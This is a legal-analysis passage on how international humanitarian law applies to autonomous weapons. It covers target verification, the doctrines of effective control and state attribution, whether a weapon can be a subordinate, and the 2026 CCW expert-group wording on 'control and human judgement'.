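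Singapore also cited ICRC commentaries that assess a weapon by its normal or expected use. This is weaker support, because that test is mainly for the legal review of new weapons, while a commander has to judge a particular attack on the valley. The treaty's wording supports Singapore better, since it refers to harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and to "feasible" precautions.

Scholars have made the same case for years. *Out of the loop* (2013), by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College and Jeffrey Thurnher, responded to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots". It argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the legal test is whether the human decision to use one was reasonable in the circumstances. Johansen's *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018) likewise describes these assessments as matters for a reasonable military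 commander's discretion.

Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafting history also favours the critics. One proposal for what became Article 57 would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had duly identified their targets as military objectives. Britain objected that this created an unrealistic absolute obligation, and Belgium argued that the duty should concern the means attackers use rather than the result. The conference settled on requiring attackers to do "everything feasible". The ICRC's demand that users "ensure" the legality of all possible strikes is rather close to the wording the conference rejected.

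Even so, the two positions are closer than they sound. The ICRC asks users to allow only for changes that are reasonably foreseeable, so a commander is not at fault for a freak event. Under Singapore's standard, a commander who never asked what else the weapon might hit is still at fault. They disagree about mistakes that are foreseeable but unlikely. Taken literally, "all possible strikes" allows no risk of such mistakes, although any weapon or soldier can hit the wrong target. A standard of reasonableness allows some risk but does not specify how much.

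States also differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. These standards are meant for someone looking at a particular object, so the user of an autonomous weapon has to translate them into an acceptable error rate before any object is in view.

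Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, also has a more fundamental objection, which is that the duty to verify a target concerns the specific thing the attacker is about to hit. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object under the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. At activation, there is no such object to examine, so nobody can complete the verification then.

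Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether this kind of target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the checks. With the Harpy drone, people decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets and how certain a match must be, and the drone performs the remaining tasks. If the law required humans to carry out all four tasks before activation, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. The ICRC does not claim that every such weapon is unlawful, so Sari concludes that the ICRC must give up its position that machines can never perform any part of the legal assessment.

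This is a strong objection to the ICRC's theory, but it relieves commanders of little responsibility. Sari agrees that those who plan or decide on the attack remain bound by duties that arise after activation. They must therefore arrange before launch for a person or a sufficiently reliable machine to complete the checks, and they cannot rely on a machine without knowing how often it makes mistakes.

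### Why a target's status must stay stable

A judgement made at activation is useful only if it is still correct when the weapon strikes. The ICRC therefore distinguishes objects that are military "by nature" from those that become military objectives through their use, location or purpose. Tanks, military radars and warships are military by nature, so their status rarely changes during a search.

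A bus carrying troops to the front is a military objective because of its use, and only while that use lasts. If it drops off the soldiers at 9:40 and picks up villagers for the return journey, it becomes a civilian object again. Its shape, speed and engine heat are much the same in both directions. A commander who activates a weapon against such buses at 9:15 might judge every bus on the road correctly at that time and still cause an unlawful strike half an hour later.

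Purpose is even harder to put into a target profile. A bridge can become a military objective because enemy forces are about to cross it, but an attacker has to infer their intentions from evidence other than sensor readings of the bridge itself. A hill that matters because of its location may lose its importance once the front moves.

According to Boulanin and colleagues, some states come close to letting a commander avoid the problem by declaring everything in a combat zone a target. These states presume that people and objects in defined areas of heavy fighting are lawful targets. International case law does not support this approach. Sari cites the Dragomir Milošević case, in which the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful. The judges required attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants,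 and civilian objects from military ones, case by case.

Even when an object is military by nature, Article 52 requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage at the time. Destroying an enemy tank abandoned for lack of fuel may still offer one, because the enemy could recover it, but destroying a burnt-out wreck probably does not. A tank parked beside a school also raises the same proportionality problem as any other target there. An advance judgement about distinction is much safer for objects that are military by nature, but the other checks are still necessary.

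People are the hardest targets to judge in advance, because their status can change within seconds. Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, while one who steals them to help the enemy does not, though a camera would record the same movements in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, but Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

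Choosing an area without civilians solves only part of this problem. If a swarm of drones attacks an isolated trench, the first explosions will leave wounded soldiers whom the remaining drones must spare. The ICRC warns that using drones that cannot recognise such soldiers could, in some circumstances, violate the ban on fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. It also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

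### Must someone be able to call the weapon back?

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful seems at first to require a live link to the weapon, because a commander who learns of a problem cannot stop the attack without one. Some states and experts also infer a need for direct supervision from the general duty of constant care for civilians. The ICRC notes that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, since the duty to cancel continues after launch.

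But many lawful weapons have no such link. A gun crew cannot recall an artillery shell, and nobody argues that this makes artillery unlawful. At the September 2026 session, Finland responded to an Irish proposal that people must remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system" by pointing out that every weapon has a point of no return. Singapore objected that the proposal seemed to require constant human control, which would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

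Norway supported wording similar to Ireland's but read it more narrowly. In its view, a person must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires that judgement, but need not control the weapon constantly. A decision before activation is therefore sometimes enough, but changing circumstances may require a new one. The United States proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible", and noted that they are sometimes not feasible.

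Pakistan worried that a state could make an advance determination in good faith and then treat its duty as complete, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon. The real weakness of relying on care alone is that a commander may plan carefully and still be unable to restrain the weapon when a patrol reports that refugees have entered the search area.

The best reading is that the law does not require a live link for every weapon, but it does require one where the link is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians. How long the weapon operates matters a great deal. Little can change during the flight of a shell, but much can change during an hour-long search. If enemy jamming is likely to cut the link, the commander should plan as though it will fail, with a shorter search or an area that civilians cannot easily enter. For weapons that nobody can monitor and stop, the ICRC wants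 self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a backup that switches them off. (A later section discusses how an operator can stop a weapon in practice.)

Software can perform part of this duty. The Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting, and Finland argued that an autonomous weapon's onboard systems can abort an attack at any point. These systems protect civilians only from changes that the sensors can detect. If a radar keeps transmitting after a ceasefire begins, the drone could still attack it unless someone can send the drone a signal to abort.

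It can also be unclear whether the same attack continues after an interruption. If an operator pauses the weapon for ten minutes and then lets it resume, this may still be the original attack, but giving the weapon a new target profile looks more like starting a new one. Boulanin and colleagues note that this distinction matters in practice, because a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended one may not.

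### An example: searching for missile launchers

An example with invented figures shows how much the limits on a search can matter. A commander wants to send a munition to search for mobile missile launchers for one hour, during which thirty civilian lorries will cross the area. The munition will encounter each lorry once, with an independent 2% chance of mistaking it for a launcher.

The munition has a 98% chance of correctly passing over a single lorry. Its chance of correctly passing over all thirty is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. The commander therefore faces about a 45% chance of at least one wrong match, even though the error rate for each lorry is only 2%.

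Now the commander cuts the search to ten minutes and a quarter of the area. If the lorries are spread evenly over time and space, an average of 1.25 (30 × 1/6 × 1/4) will cross the smaller area during the search. The chance of a wrong match falls to about 2.5%. The table also shows the effect of reducing the error rate instead.

| Search | Error rate per lorry | Average number of lorries | Chance of at least one wrong match |
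|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One hour, whole area | 2% | 30 | About 45% |
| Ten minutes, a quarter of the area | 2% | 1.25 | About 2.5% |
| One hour, whole area | 0.1% | 30 | About 3% |

The error rate for lorries also differs from the chance that a particular match is wrong. Suppose there is exactly one launcher in the area and the munition is certain to recognise it. Such searches would average one correct match and 0.6 wrong ones, so only about five matches in eight would be launchers. This would satisfy a "more likely than not" standard, but hardly "reasonable certainty". If the launcher is in the smaller area during the shorter search, about 98% of matches would be correct. If there is no launcher, every match is wrong, however good the sensor is. Intelligence about whether a launcher is there therefore matters as much as the quality of the software.

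In the ICRC's view, the hour-long search would be unlawful, because the commander can reasonably expect civilian lorries to trigger strikes. It would also be hard to defend under Singapore's standard, at least if the shorter search was feasible. At 2.5%, the two standards may give different answers. A literal requirement that every possible strike be lawful still rules out the attack, but a reasonable commander might accept the remaining risk after taking every feasible precaution. The smaller search is also less likely to find the launcher. If the launcher could be anywhere in the original area, there is only a one-in-four chance that it is in the part the munition searches.

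Assuming that the errors are independent is also optimistic. If the munition misidentifies one common model of lorry as a launcher, it may make the same error with every vehicle in a convoy of that model. The commander would not learn of this risk from tests that report only an average error rate for all lorries.

Proportionality is a separate question because it concerns civilian harm from striking a real launcher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the launcher is beside a filling station, where a strike would kill six civilians, and that a strike anywhere else would kill none. The expected harm is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 civilian deaths. A commander might consider this acceptable for destroying a launcher, and more readily if the whole operation counted as one attack.

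The ICRC's view does not allow this averaging, because each engagement is a separate attack. The strike beside the filling station must be lawful on its own, with six expected deaths weighed against the advantage of destroying that launcher. Six deaths may not be excessive if the launcher is about to fire at a city, but they may well be if it is empty and waiting for repairs. If they are excessive, the 90% chance of finding the launcher elsewhere does not make the strike at the station lawful.

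Commanders must weigh probabilities in ordinary attacks too. A pilot bombing a launcher in plain view may not know whether a car will pass at the moment of impact, and has to include that risk in the expected harm. But the filling station is fixed and mapped, so the commander knows in advance what a strike there would do. Averaging would let the commander accept a strike that anyone who saw the launcher beside the pumps would have to refuse.

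Sari goes further and argues that nobody can judge proportionality until the weapon has found its actual target. Those responsible then have three options. A person can make the assessment during the mission, which slows the attack. Software can make it, although current systems lack the necessary judgement. Or the weapon can break off whenever it detects possible civilian harm, which makes it much less useful. The commander can deal with the filling station more simply, by excluding it and a safety margin around it from the search area before launch. This doesn't work for a family that parks beside the launcher twenty minutes later.

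## What does "effective control" mean in international law?

A commander who must judge an attack in advance, and stop it if circumstances change, needs some control over the weapon. Some writers call this "effective control", but international law already uses that phrase for two tests, neither of which is about weapons. One concerns a superior's power over subordinates who commit crimes, and the other a state's power over an armed group outside its own forces. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that the phrase has a different meaning in each.

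### A superior's control over subordinates

Command responsibility is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes if the forces that committed them were under the commander's effective control, the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to exercise control properly, the commander knew or should have known of them (a later section covers this element), and the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures against them.

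The leading case on effective control concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in central Bosnia where Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces held Bosnian Serbs in 1992. Guards murdered, tortured and raped prisoners. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp, although no document appointed him commander. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him in 1998 because in practice the guards answered to him. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated military supplies in the area and had considerable standing there, because he had no authority over the guards. The appeals judges upheld both findings in 2001. They treated effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct, and held that even substantial influence without that ability is not enough.

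Rank therefore matters less than what a superior can make people do. As Buchan and Tsagourias explain, formal command only creates a presumption of effective control, which the accused can rebut. Judges at the International Criminal Court have listed ten signs of effective control, including the power to issue orders that troops follow, to discipline or replace them, and to send them into combat and withdraw them. If troops ignore a superior's orders or answer only to someone else, that is a sign that the superior lacks effective control.

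The list comes from the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement. In 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president fight off a coup attempt. The troops murdered, raped and pillaged, while Bemba remained mainly in Congo. In 2016 the trial judges found that he had effective control from a distance and convicted him. In June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority did not change the definition of effective control. They held that the trial judges had underestimated how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate crimes abroad, and had wrongly found that Bemba failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

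On this reasoning, distance does not by itself remove effective control, but it can limit the measures that a court expects. That limit is unlikely to help the remote commander of an autonomous weapon much, because a commander with a live link to the weapon may be able to stop it with a single command, whereas Bemba had difficulty finding out what people had done in another country.

### A state's control over an armed group

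When the people who carry out a strike are not part of the state, a court must decide whether the strike is still the state's act. It usually starts with the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for the actions of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have disagreed about how much control this requires.

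The strict meaning of "effective control" comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided in 1986. In the early 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped choose their targets. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the contras' attacks on civilians. The court disagreed because there was no proof that the United States had "directed or enforced" the violations. General control over a force, even a heavily dependent one, was not enough. The United States had to have effective control of the particular operations in which the violations occurred. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, which included having mines laid in Nicaraguan waters.

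The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who took part in abuses against Muslims and Croats. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, so the appeals judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. They held that "overall control" of an organised armed group is enough, even without proof that the state directed a particular operation. A state has overall control if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, in addition to funding or equipping it. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still generally required specific instructions from the state.

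The ICJ returned to the dispute in 2007, when it decided a genocide case that Bosnia had brought in 1993. It found that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The court accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for classifying a war as international, but found that it stretched state responsibility too far. It applied the stricter effective control test to the killings and concluded that Serbia had not committed genocide. But it found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it did not use its influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented, arguing that overall control is the better test when a state and an armed group share the aim of committing international crimes.

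The same kind of power can meet the test for superiors but not the test for states. A general who can discipline and withdraw a brigade has effective control over its soldiers, even if the general did not help plan the raid in which they killed prisoners. A state with the same power over a foreign militia would not have effective control of such a raid unless the state also directed it.

### When a state's own soldiers use the weapon

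When a state's own soldiers use an autonomous weapon, their conduct is attributed to the state without any need to show effective or overall control. Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, is an act of the state. Article 91 of AP I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, concludes that an attack by the armed forces is the state's act whatever weapon they choose. Attribution extends to soldiers who exceed their authority, such as a sergeant who launches a munition outside the area in the orders. Some scholars think that Article 91 covers even soldiers who act privately, since it is often hard to tell in war whether a soldier is acting officially.

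*State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, by Boutin, argues that because states act only through human beings, a state is responsible for a breach only if human conduct caused or helped to cause it. Boutin sees a possible gap in responsibility when an operator has no control over the outcome, because the operator may then have done nothing that the law can attribute to the state.

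According to Gaeta, Boutin finds a sufficient human link where an operator directly controls the system, where the operator can override it, and where the system only advises the operator. In practice, an operator may be unable to override a system in time or to reject its advice, so in those cases Boutin looks to the people who decided to use the system. She considers the link too weak only where nobody can intervene after launch. For such weapons, she proposes applying Article 8 to the machine itself, as something that acts under the state's direction or control.

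Gaeta's reply is persuasive. If the decision to use a weapon connects the state to the weapon's effects when an operator's override is largely theoretical, it must also do so when there is no override. Attribution also does not depend on causation, an objection that Verfassungsblog (2024) shares. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. A soldier who launches a munition is performing a function of the state, which is enough for attribution. Whether the strike was also a breach is a separate question. Gaeta warns that on any other view of attribution, a state could disown a strike on civilians by blaming software that nobody can explain.

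*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), by Magdalena Pacholska, suggests another approach for weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework. If states ever field such weapons, the law could treat them as state agents, much like state organs. This would make a difference only if such a weapon could start an attack that no person had launched. Even then, the state would be responsible for the conduct of the officials who left the weapon armed.

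### Militias and contractors

The control tests matter when someone outside the armed forces activates the weapon. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, gives the example of Hamas, which she says uses AI-enabled weapons that come mainly from Iran. She prefers the overall control test for such cases. In her view, opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation.

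The ICJ has rejected that test for attribution, so a claimant could not rely on it there. Zigane's argument also treats control over the militia and control over the software as the same thing. A court would need to know only whether the state controlled the operation in which the militia used the drone, not why the drone chose a particular truck. Autonomy could make that control easier to prove. If the supplier must approve each mission or load new target profiles before every raid, its computers may hold a record of its part in each operation, which a shipment of rifles would not leave. But a state that hands over the drones and has no further involvement has done less than the United States did for the contras.

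Which rule applies to contractors depends on their relationship with the state. If an army incorporates a company's staff into its own units, their conduct counts as that of its soldiers. Article 5 of the Commission's articles covers companies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority. Article 8 applies to other companies, and specific instructions from the state are enough to attribute their conduct to it. A technician who launches a drone at a bridge on an officer's instructions acts for the state. If the technician then attacks a second bridge on their own initiative, the state is probably not responsible for that strike unless it had effective control of the operation.

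| Who activates the weapon | Is the strike the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A soldier, even one who exceeds orders | Yes, without any test of control |
| A company exercising governmental authority under national law | Yes, if it acts in that role |
| A militia or company carrying out the state's specific instructions | Yes |
| A militia whose operation the state directs | Yes, because the state has effective control |
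| An organised militia that the state equips and helps to plan its campaign, without directing the operation | No for the ICJ, but yes under the Tadić test |
| A militia that only received the weapon from the state | No under either test |

Where the table's answer is "no", the state may still be responsible for breaking an obligation of its own, such as the duty under the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for IHL.

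### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Some scholars want to apply the test for superiors to autonomous weapons, treating the weapon as the subordinate and the person in charge of it as the superior. This is attractive because command responsibility also covers commanders who failed to prevent a war crime, and a court may otherwise struggle to convict a commander who never intended one.

Buchan and Tsagourias make this case for autonomous cyber weapons. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Its makers could not contact it once it was inside. They argue that soldiers and weapons both act with some independence, within limits set by a system of command. A commander can instruct a weapon, monitor it, change its task and withdraw it, so most of the signs from the Bemba trial apply. In their view, a weapon that carries out an order in an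 unexpected way is not disobeying, because it has only processed the information differently. They would exclude a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal outside the commander's framework. In exceptional cases, they would also treat a programmer as a superior alongside the commander.

According to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023), Peter Margulies proposed in 2017 modifying command responsibility to cover unlawful acts by machines. He would also require commanders to understand the technology well enough to recognise whether its use is lawful. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining "meaningful human control", a policy term for control that is sufficient in law and ethics.

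Spadaro, who teaches international law at Utrecht, rejects the idea that a weapon can be a subordinate, because effective control is control over people and a weapon is a tool. Commanders restrict, replace and withdraw every kind of weapon, but nobody proposes to treat non-autonomous weapons as subordinates. The power to promote or discipline, one of the signs of effective control in Bemba, makes no sense for a machine. Armies also train soldiers assuming they have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment if training fails.

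Spadaro's main objection is that superiors are liable only for their subordinates' crimes, and a crime requires a guilty mind, which a machine cannot have. By her account, Buchan and Tsagourias answer that it is enough for the weapon to carry out the prohibited act, such as striking civilians. They compare the weapon to a soldier who cannot be punished because of an excuse such as diminished mental capacity, but whose superior may still be liable. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, while a machine can never form the required intent.

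She also argues that nobody can have effective control over a weapon, because superiors must be able to punish subordinates or refer them for prosecution, and nobody can do this to a weapon. This argument is weaker, because the Čelebići test is an ability to prevent *or* punish, and a commander can prevent a strike by switching the weapon off. Buchan and Tsagourias also note that the Bemba trial judges took "repress", the word in the Rome Statute, to include restraining and subduing, which a commander can do to a machine. But the objection about crime still defeats the proposal under existing law, because without a crime the superior has nothing to be liable for. Changing the law to remove the requirement of a crime would, as Spadaro warns, make people liable for a machine's malfunctions on a standard of mere negligence.

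Treating the weapon as a soldier could also limit the liability of the people in charge of it. *War Torts*, by Rebecca Crootof (2016), considers what would follow if a court compared the weapon to a soldier who goes rogue. The person who deployed it would be directly liable for a serious violation only if they had ordered the unlawful act or otherwise directly contributed to it. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that effective control becomes doubtful when a weapon acts too fast for its commander or operates where no signal can reach it. Their version of the doctrine would therefore be least reliable for the most autonomous weapons.

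Superiors still have command responsibility for the people who use the weapon. According to Spadaro, they may have to train operators to understand and deactivate it, limit where and for how long operators use it, and obtain reports on its strikes. If a malfunction leads to a violation of the law, they may have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. If an operator commits a war crime with a weapon that the operator and the superior both know is faulty, the superior can be liable for failing to prevent it.

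*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) finds it unclear what a responsible chain of command looks like for these weapons. So many people contribute to an attack that it may be hard to establish whose crime the commander should have prevented.

### Does control create the duty?

No court appears to have set a test for how much control a person must have over a weapon. The closest rulings concern weapons that were too inaccurate for the attack. In 2007 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić of crimes that included rocket attacks on Zagreb. It found that the unguided rockets his forces fired from the limit of their range could not hit specific targets.

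Without a ruling, lawyers have to reason from the purpose of control. Control could be the source of an operator's duties, so that someone without control has none, or it could be what a person needs to meet duties that exist anyway.

The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Limaj case that, under command responsibility, a superior's duty to act rests on a position of command and the power to control the perpetrators. This makes sense for human troops, because an officer should not have to answer for troops who obey someone else, and those troops have legal duties of their own. A weapon has no legal duties, so if its operator's duties ended when control was lost, there might be nobody left with a duty to protect the civilians in its path.

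Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition at 2:00 to search for armoured vehicles, and switches off the radio link so the enemy cannot detect the signal. At 2:20 a patrol reports that refugees are entering the area. If the duty comes from control, the operator owes the refugees nothing by then, and an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons it cannot recall.

Defenders of this view could reply that switching off the link was itself an exercise of control, for which the operator must answer. But if the manufacturer built the munition without a link, the operator never had control over it in flight, and defenders would have to say that launching it was the relevant act of control. The theory would then differ little from Article 57 of AP I, which ties the duties to the decision to attack.

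Treating control as a condition for meeting the duty is more convincing. On this view, anyone who decides on an attack must either keep enough control to comply or choose a different way to attack. Buchan and Tsagourias support this, writing that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon where they have no control over it. The ICJ reasoned similarly that Serbia had a duty to prevent genocide even though it lacked effective control of the killers, and that what it had to do depended on how much influence it had.

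On this view, the law requires only feasible precautions, so the operator's inability to stop the munition at 2:20 is not itself the breach. The important decision was the one at 2:00. If refugees were foreseeable and the operator could have kept the link on without serious danger, launching the munition without it was unlawful. If enemy jamming cut the link despite careful planning, there may be no breach.

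If a junior operator switched off the link on a commander's orders, the commander must answer for that choice. But the operator must still pass on the patrol's report, because someone else may be able to warn the refugees.

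## What have states agreed about human control?

On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, an expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus that autonomous weapons need "control and human judgement" if their use is to comply with the law. This is the nearest thing to a common standard, because no court has decided how much control a person must have over a weapon. The group did not settle how much control is needed or how far it must continue after launch, and its report does not bind states.

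The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later moved the discussions to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where delegates speak for their governments. The UN's transcripts of the 2026 meetings come from speech-recognition software and are not official records. They contain some obvious errors, such as "controlling human judgment" for "control and human judgment".

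### From responsibility to control

States first agreed on responsibility. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*, the group noted in its 2018 report that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. In 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, which repeat this point and add that "human-machine interaction" should ensure lawful use. This interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles mention control only in connection with the chain of command. This wording left open how much influence anyone must have over a weapon's strikes, because a sailor who switches a ship's gun to automatic mode is already interacting with a machine.

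From 2024 the group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected possible provisions in a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. The July 2024 version referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), the British campaign group Article 36 welcomed a sentence that classed weapons with only nominal human input after activation as lacking such involvement. By November "control" had replaced "involvement", and the draft would have banned the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

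The group's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December no longer contains this ban. It states instead that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful. Under the ban, a commander who used an uncontrolled weapon would have broken a rule even if no civilian was ever in danger. The December wording treats control as a way of complying with other rules.

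"Context-appropriate" means that the amount and timing of control can vary. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair asked delegations during 2025 whether the phrase means that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If it does, a crew that launches a radar-seeking Harpy can be in control of it, provided they chose the area and the target profile carefully enough.

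### The measures in the December 2025 text

The December text also listed measures through which states "should ensure" judgement and control:

- **Chain of command:** People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- **Scale:** Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, which includes limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
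- **Mission parameters:** The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- **Deactivation:** People can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" it has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it.
- **Place and target:** The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

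Most of these measures are put in place before launch. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search ten square kilometres for forty minutes and allows it two strikes. After the second strike, it must stop until someone authorises more. Nobody has to watch the munition for this limit to work. The fourth measure doesn't require constant supervision either, because its "and/or" means that a weapon nobody can recall still complies if it switches itself off.

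The text does not identify who must make the judgement. The first measure requires an assessment "by a human", which could be a commander, a planner or the operator. An earlier Chair's summary was a little more specific. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, it proposed that states ensure that "a human operator or commander" exercises judgement over the operational context. The vaguer wording allows for the division of tasks in real attacks, but it also means that a state could formally comply by having someone far from the battlefield make the assessment.

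The Chair had also moved the control requirement from the part of the text on existing IHL to the part on specific obligations for autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move contributed to a dispute, which lasted until the final night, over whether the requirement adds to existing law. States can refuse a new obligation, but they all have to meet the requirement now if it only spells out their existing duties under Article 57 of AP I and customary law.

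### What changed between July and September 2026

On 7 July 2026 the Chair circulated a draft of the group's final report, with "human judgement and control" in paragraph 36. The draft kept the substance of the first four December measures. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep paragraph 36 at its current level of detail, but regretted the removal of the restriction on types of target.

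The Chair offered new wording for the control paragraphs during the final session, which began on 31 August, and circulated a complete revised draft on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph under which states "shall" refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained, according to the United Nations transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" could weaken existing obligations. Deleting the paragraph avoided both problems but left the point to future negotiations.

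More changes followed in the last two days. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted in September 2026 |
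|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase for control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Included | Removed |
| Duty not to make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Included | Included | Removed |
| Knowledge of how the weapon behaves | People must understand its capabilities, limits and anticipated effects | It must also be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | These four terms are gone, but people must be able to understand its use and anticipated effects |

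The last row matters to anyone who must judge an attack in advance, because commanders can limit only the effects they can foresee. Even some states that wanted to keep the four terms had found them hard to apply. Australia asked for "adequately" predictable because no weapon is perfectly predictable. Britain pointed out, in another United Nations transcript, that none of the technical terms has a distinct legal meaning, and that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing how software reached its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision maker. The remaining requirement, that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, covers the most important part of this, but it gives a tester or procurement official much less to check.

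The final report's definition of the weapons it covers excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined "the specific target or specific group of targets". States debated how narrow that choice must be. According to a United Nations transcript, Norway said that a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road would count as such a group, because its members are together in space and time, but "enemy vehicles" would not. On the last day, according to the United Nations, the Chair put on record a similar understanding that a system remains an autonomous weapon if it picks objects from within a class itself.

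Norway's reading helps with a case that the Pentagon's directive leaves unclear, in which a drone swarm arrives after its target formation has scattered. Under that reading, tanks that have dispersed across the area are no longer the group that the brigade chose. If the drones then search for any tank, they are selecting targets from a class, so the rules on control apply to them.

### Does "human" have to qualify "control"?

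States spent much of the September session discussing a change to the phrase "human judgment and control" that would swap the two nouns and attach the adjective to only one of them. Israel welcomed the change, according to the United Nations transcript. It had objected that the original wording, by presenting judgment and control as a single concept, could suggest that a person must control the system throughout its operation.

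Pakistan wanted to keep the old phrase. It argued that only people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that a text which attaches "human" to "judgment" but not to "control" could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch made the same request in its statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and considered the existing phrase a major concession already, but it would accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the substance.

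Britain gave the best reason for the new wording. It said that the law addresses a person, who makes the judgements about expected harm and military advantage that Article 57 requires. Armed forces then give effect to these judgements through measures of control, and having a person act at that moment is only one such measure. For example, a commander who judges that a valley will be free of civilians until noon could use a timer as the measure of control, setting the munition to switch itself off at noon.

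Pakistan's fear would be justified if the report contained only the phrase, but the Chair has confirmed that the adopted report also specifies how control and judgement are exercised. The Chair's proposal that week had stated that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly", and Greece accepted the reversal for that reason. Still, people will quote the short phrase, and they already word it differently. Human Rights Watch reports that the text affirms the need for "human control and judgment", while Türkiye speaks of "control and human judgment".

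### Who must decide about the particular attack?

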